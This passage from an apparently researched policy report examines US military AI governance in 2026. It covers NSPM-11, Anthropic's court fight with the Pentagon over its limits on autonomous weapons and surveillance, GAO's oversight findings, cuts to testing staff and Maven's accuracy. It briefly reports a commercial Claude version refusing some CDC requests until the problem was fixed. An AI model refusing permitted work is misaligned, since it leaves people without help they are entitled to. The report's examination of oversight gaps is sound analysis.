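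Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change between the two administrations. Both wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI does. He mainly doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy that depends on accountability and respect for the law.

The privacy group EPIC is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum affirms rights in words only. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 cancelled that framework without a similar replacement. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the privacy of American citizens, although noncitizens in the United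 States have constitutional rights too. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the White House kept the language on accountability but no longer requires several layers of review before deployment.

Horowitz and EPIC disagree less than they seem to. The principles mostly remain, but many of the procedures are gone. The procedures probably matter more for AI safety, because required reviews can find faults. The new test methods could make up for some of the loss if they are good, but they are less likely to replace the protections EPIC cares about, which were mostly for people outside the armed forces.

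### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic relaxed its rules for them well before the dispute began. The public version has safeguards that can intervene when someone seems to be using it to cause harm. In Claude Gov, the version for national security work, these safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Claude Gov's usage rules were also looser and allowed offensive cyber operations.

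In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws weren't written to deal with. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

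Hegseth held that elected leaders and the law decide how America fights, and that no company should have a veto. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael's concern is fair, since no commander wants to call a supplier during a missile attack.

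Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that press accounts linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, which existed only in the contract.

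On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. The government evidently still wanted the company's capabilities. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

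### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws, and got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military supply chains | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated for criticism | The exclusion was over a contract term |
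| Result | Set aside the label | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a loss of trust, which the judge found came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that good motives didn't matter. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges reasoned that the armed forces can't use one version of Claude forever, and that Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, had made a related point about the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces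 when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant the 2018 law to cover deliberate sabotage, not a company that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for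 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is good evidence that military demand pushes against the limits developers set for themselves. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a leaked memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. But Anthropic kept its last two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Keeping them would have been much harder for a company that got most of its income from the Pentagon.

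Dropping a usage limit doesn't make a model more capable, and it doesn't stop anyone's safety research. Dropping the limit on autonomous weapons removes Anthropic's warning that Claude isn't ready for that job. The Pentagon may be able to judge this better than Anthropic, because it knows the job and Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude to do. But the Pentagon then needs people to make that judgement. Anthropic hears about failures in military use only if the Pentagon reports them, so its safety researchers may learn little from an important group of users.

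### When security policy slows a release

In June 2026 the government also used security powers to hold AI models back. Lawfare described the events that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary system to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

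Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and this report counts such rivalry as part of military demand, even though nobody was buying anything in this case. Racing models predict that rivalry will make everyone hurry, but here a security agency's powers took two AI models off the market for 19 days.

The delay was short, and it applied to customers' access. Anthropic could presumably keep using the models for its own research, so development may not have slowed at all. A delay also improves safety only if somebody uses the time to test, and early access looks more useful for that. If Pentagon testers could start 30 days before a release and still had 30 days after it, they would have twice as long to test without missing Hegseth's deadline.

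### What GAO found

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Its 2022 plan assumes that trust will speed up adoption by reducing people's hesitation, which is the optimistic argument about armies and trust in official form. The plan has 64 parts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO found 29 of them still incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon had therefore finished 35 in about four years, and at that rate the rest would take more than three years. (The parts differ in size, so this is only a rough guide.)

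The AI office got approval in 2023 for ten responsible-AI posts, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the office used to report directly to the deputy defence secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon had it report to the under secretary for research instead, to drive AI adoption.

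Checking 378 uses of AI would be too much for three people, and it isn't their job. The armed services and agencies carry out most of the plan themselves, with guidance and tools from the central office. They also have a council where they can share problems, but it didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council has since met again but still has no charter.

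GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI system each. Nine had set up an oversight body or taken steps towards one. But four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would monitor their system's output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent couldn't get responsible-AI tools on secret networks. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers wouldn't reveal enough about their data and algorithms. GAO warns that ten systems out of 378 are too few to describe the whole department. The results also don't show how often any of the ten systems fails.

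The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing problem. But several earlier GAO recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May.

Some of these weaknesses in oversight are older than the January strategy and the current administration. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had ordered an AI policy in February 2022 and still had only drafts in June 2024. The push for speed then put more work on offices that were already behind.

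### Fewer weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed forces were buying weapons that didn't work as promised. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its use of contractors.

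Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work does overlap, since each armed service has its own testers. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to judge its test results generously, as the old nuclear safety reviews showed, and the central office exists to check those results independently. It is also a natural place to build AI expertise that no single service has. It now has to oversee conventional weapons and a fast-growing number of autonomous ones with half the staff.

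The Pentagon could recover some of this capacity if it builds the AI test range that NSPM-11 calls for and hires people to run it. The range would suit AI better than traditional trials, which usually assume that a weapon won't change after testing. Like the research, though, it depends on funding from Congress.

### Results from the field

The public knows very little about how well military AI works in use. Some of the best figures, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, concern Maven. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The armed forces still used it to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East, with people checking its suggestions, because software can search far more images than people can.

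The figures are nearly three years old, and the current software is probably much better. Still, the figures show that an army will field a system much less reliable than a human if it is fast enough to be useful. Human checking makes this safer, but it works less well as the number of pictures grows. An analyst who has ten seconds for each suggestion may start to accept whatever the software proposes.

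Claude's record is more encouraging but rests on even less evidence. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about the model's performance. The main recorded complaint came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the commercial version it was using refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Users can easily notice a refusal, but they might never complain about an intelligence summary that is wrong but plausible.

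### Are AI companies weakening military standards?

In 2025, before most of these events, Khlaaf and Myers West argued that engineers of nuclear and defence systems have to keep the risk of a dangerous failure below an accepted limit. They think AI companies have replaced this idea of safety with vaguer ones of their own and used talk of an arms race to get language models into military work before the models can meet the old limits. They want the models to face the same assessments as any other system that can kill people.

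Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent makes a mistake on one task in 100, and one mistake in 1,000 leads to a death. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one death is about 1%, which is about 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit for an "improbable" accident in MIL-STD-882.

The events of 2026 mostly support Khlaaf and Myers West about the direction of change. A defence secretary has put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", and a board can waive the Pentagon's own rules. There is less support for the claim that companies are the ones responsible. In the best-documented dispute, the company argued that its product wasn't reliable enough for a weapon, and the government wanted the restriction on that use removed. Hegseth wanted freedom to use Claude within the law, which doesn't mean he planned to put it in an autonomous weapon. The companies still share responsibility,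 since they sought the work and loosened their safeguards to get it. The old standards were also stricter on paper than in practice, as the long delays in making nuclear weapons safer showed.

Nguyen has reason to hope that speed and assurance can go together. If 3 million staff use a chatbot, they will find more of its faults in a week than a laboratory could in months, provided someone collects the reports. Another way to combine the two would be to run a fast-changing AI model in a sealed compartment, as HACMS did with the helicopter's camera software. The armed forces could then install a new model every month without retesting the flight controls.

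Neither method would stop a recognition system from choosing the wrong target. Hegseth wants rapid trials in which failure speeds up learning, which is close to the trial-and-error method that missile engineers gave up in the 1960s. Trial and error still makes sense for software that fills in forms or plans truck routes, where a failure wastes an afternoon. For a weapon that picks its own targets, somebody has to estimate the chance of a fatal mistake before it enters service, and nobody yet has a dependable way to do that for neural networks, even with much longer than 30 days.
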